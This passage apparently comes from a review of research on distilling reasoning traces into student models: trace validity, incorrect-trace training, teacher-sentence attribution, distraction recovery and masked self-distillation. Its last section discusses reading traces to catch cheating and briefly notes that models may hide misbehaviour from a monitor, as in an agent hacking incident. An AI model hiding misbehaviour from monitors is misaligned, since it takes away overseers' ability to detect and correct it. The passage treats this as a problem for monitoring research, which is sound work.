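Earlier work had taken the lack of unnecessary steps in iGSM models' traces as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, and its own traces did the same. They also kept the text of some problems but asked about a different quantity. The model sometimes kept working towards the original quantity, and in a harder version of this test, 9.6% of its traces with correct answers had unnecessary steps. They conclude that the lack of unnecessary steps comes from the training data and the way the questions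 are posed. That seems too strong, because the other 90% of those traces still left out everything the new question didn't need.

Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They didn't measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer, and they warn against applying their numbers directly to leading models. Accuracy at 23 operations differed by ten points between two training runs, but 68% of right answers had valid traces in both.

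### Correct and incorrect traces as teaching material

The usual filter checks only answers, so some students train on invalid steps. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested how much this matters by training students on deliberately wrong traces.

A fixed rule, not a teacher model, generated the traces. Each trace named the type of question and then quoted the facts needed to answer it. One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed by Haigazian University. A correct trace names the relation "during" and quotes the sentence about the History Museum of Armenia. An incorrect trace names another relation and quotes a sentence about another employer, but ends in the same correct answer.

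The three datasets were CoTemp QA, which asks about events that overlap in time; MARCO, which has real search queries with web passages; and bAbI, which has short artificial stories.

| Student and dataset | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion, CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama, 1 billion, CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion, CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
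| Qwen, 1.7 billion, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama, 1 billion, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces gave better answers than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. Two of the seven differences were small enough to be chance, and of the other five, three favored correct traces and two favored incorrect ones. The table supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that valid traces don't reliably lead to better answers.

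But this is weaker evidence about GSM8K than it might seem. Correct traces clearly beat bare answers in only one of the seven rows, so these students mostly didn't need the steps, and it could hardly matter whether the steps were valid. On GSM8K, PaLM's traces did clearly help the T5 students.

Oddly, in the MARCO results, the Qwen student trained on wrong passages quoted the right passage more often (52.5% of the time) than the one trained on right passages (40.6%). Either many of the "wrong" passages were close to the right ones or the scoring of the quotations was lenient.

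A student trained on correct traces could still produce wrong ones at test time. On bAbI, such a student answered 22.6% of the questions correctly with a correct trace and 71.5% correctly with a wrong trace. Some of these errors are trivial, since a trace counts as wrong if it names the wrong type of question, even when the student finds the right facts.

Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on GSM8K by Uesato and colleagues, in which people marked the errors in models' solutions. Models trained with feedback only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on each step, but more of their right answers depended on wrong steps. A filter that checks only final answers is likely to have a similar weakness.

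### Which sentences come from the teacher

Even a valid trace may owe little to distillation, because the student might have written the same thing before. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced each sentence in a student's response to its likely source. They gave the response to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, and measured how probable each model found each sentence. For a sentence of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, they used

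$$p = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p_k\right)$$

which is an average that doesn't penalise long sentences. If the teacher finds a sentence much more probable than the original student does, it counts as the teacher's. If the teacher and original student roughly agree but the distilled student rates it differently, usually higher, Liu and colleagues call it "boosted", meaning that distillation strengthened an existing habit.

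They applied this to three distilled models, including two students of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 and the GPQA Diamond science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. In the two DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in responses with right answers, and boosted sentences were more common in responses with wrong answers.

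Student models use what they learned from the teacher on new problems. The method traces where a sentence came from but doesn't check whether it is true, so a mistake copied from the teacher still counts as the teacher's. The link between teacher-like text and correct answers is also only a correlation, and it could arise if easy problems bring out more teacher-like text.

Liu and colleagues tested the link by choosing the training traces with the most teacher sentences. In four experiments, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing traces at random. In one experiment, the score rose from 56.2 to 58.7, but choosing the longest trace gave 57.9, so most of the gain may have come from length.

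*Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compares the kinds of steps that DeepSeek-R1 and three of its students take, such as calculating or breaking down a problem. The students could reproduce the teacher's pattern under some conditions but departed from it on simpler mathematics problems. GSM8K is simple by the standards of these models, so a student that follows the teacher's pattern on hard problems may not follow it on GSM8K.

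### Students inherit poor recovery

Correct traces can also pass on a weakness that does not show up in them as an error. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested whether models can recover from a distraction. They took a problem that a model could solve, cut off its reasoning partway through, and inserted the start of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then had to continue and answer the original question.

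High scores on mathematics benchmarks didn't predict high recovery rates. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score of 15 models, 82.6%, but recovered 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

To test whether students inherit this, Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B and from two teachers with similar benchmark scores, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which recover 79.7% and 71.8% of the time. The students reached similar scores on MATH-500, but those taught by AM-Thinking recovered significantly less often, regardless of where in the reasoning the distraction appeared.

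Filtering for right answers can't catch this weakness, since every training trace had passed that filter. Li and Goyal think the weakness is in the teacher's style of reasoning. The way a response opens may be part of that style. Most models recovered much better when the test left in place their first paragraph, which usually restates the question, but even then AM-Thinking recovered less than 60% of the time.

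Reinforcement learning after distillation raised recovery by 15 to 29 points and closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Li and Goyal suggest that it helps because the student makes its own mistakes and is rewarded for recovering from them, while correct traces show only success. Because the inserted text was about an unrelated problem, the test may not predict how well a student notices a wrong step in its own solution.

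They also tried the reverse, starting models on a stronger model's reasoning, much as in the prefix-recovery test described earlier, for problems the models could almost never solve alone. On the mathematics problems shared by all the models, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. Models didn't always use the valid steps they were given. Across each model's own set of problems, 18.6% of the supplied passages already contained the right answer, and models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one.

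### Answering with few written steps

If a model can do some of the work internally, a student might learn to leave most of its steps unwritten. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to do this in *Masked Self-Distillation*. The teacher was a copy of the model with long reasoning switched on, and the student was a copy with it switched off. The teacher first wrote a full trace for each problem. The student then wrote its own response without access to that trace, and the teacher, which had access to the trace, scored every token of the response.

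The table shows the results of hiding the whole trace from the student. The student in the graph-colouring column trained separately on that task, which is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K (%) | Tokens per GSM8K response | AIME 2025 (%) | Graph colouring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 86.1 | 258 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
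| Student after training | 91.4 | 302 | 17.8 | 11.5 |
| Teacher | 94.2 | 2,332 | 61.1 | 91.9 |

On GSM8K, the student closed 65% of the gap with the teacher using 302 tokens, about an eighth as many as the teacher used. That is enough for a short worked solution and slightly more than the student wrote before distillation, so it wasn't answering without steps. Kalwar and colleagues describe the result as moving the hidden reasoning into the model's parameters, but the student may just have learned to write better short solutions.

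The other two columns show that the student gained nothing on AIME. On graph colouring, its responses were only 67 tokens long and it did worse than before training. GSM8K evidently needs so little written reasoning that a high score on it can't show whether a student can solve problems that need more.

Hiding only part of the trace worked much better on graph colouring. Students trained with 30% to 70% of it hidden scored 96% to 98%, higher than the teacher, while using roughly half to two thirds as many tokens. Their traces seemed to begin in the middle of the reasoning, so a reader can't check the missing steps even if every step shown is valid.

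Because teacher and student were the same model, these results don't show what a small student can learn from a large teacher. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati) applies the idea to a Qwen2.5 student with an eighth of its teacher's parameters, on GSM8K and a number puzzle. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher also learned graph colouring from partly hidden traces. The student scored 30 to 40 points higher than the same small model did with its own long reasoning.

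### Reading traces to supervise a student

Developers and safety researchers read traces to find mistakes, cheating and other unwanted behaviour. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied the traces of a large group of interacting agents involved in a hacking incident. Traces from a distilled student need to be read with particular care, because the student is trained to produce text like its teacher's. The iGSM model that wrote about canned peas shows that a well-formed solution can come from training alone.

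A supervisor should compare each step with the problem or the source documents, because many of the faulty iGSM traces looked sound when read alone. The check should include problems longer than those in training, because invalid traces became common only on these longer problems.

Traces are more informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve internally, since the model then depends on what it writes. Puduppully and colleagues cite evidence that models have difficulty hiding misbehaviour from a monitor on such tasks. They add that a trace the model needs can still be wrong. On easy problems, the student may be able to write almost anything and still answer correctly.

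Prompting a small student model to check its own reasoning is unlikely to help much. In Advani's experiments, prompts to criticise the reasoning or verify each step lowered the step scores in 78% of cases, though the average effect was small. Advani also trained a classifier that flags flawed traces in a few milliseconds. It agreed well with the judges' verdicts (F1 of 0.86), but because it was trained on those verdicts, it will tend to repeat their mistakes.

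Traces that are easier to read can also produce less accurate students. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate students in most cases, but readers rated them only about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 for clarity and related qualities. The traces written by rule scored 4.6 to 4.9 and produced the weakest students of the four. A developer who wants both accuracy and readability may have to train for the answer first, produce the explanation separately, and then check it against what the student did.

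For GSM8K, supervisors could learn a lot by hand-checking a few hundred correct answers from the same student model before and after distillation. If 40 out of 200 correct answers had invalid steps, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 15% to 26%, narrow enough to reveal a large change. They would need to include longer problems than those in the training data and count mistakes that affect the solution separately from loose wording.
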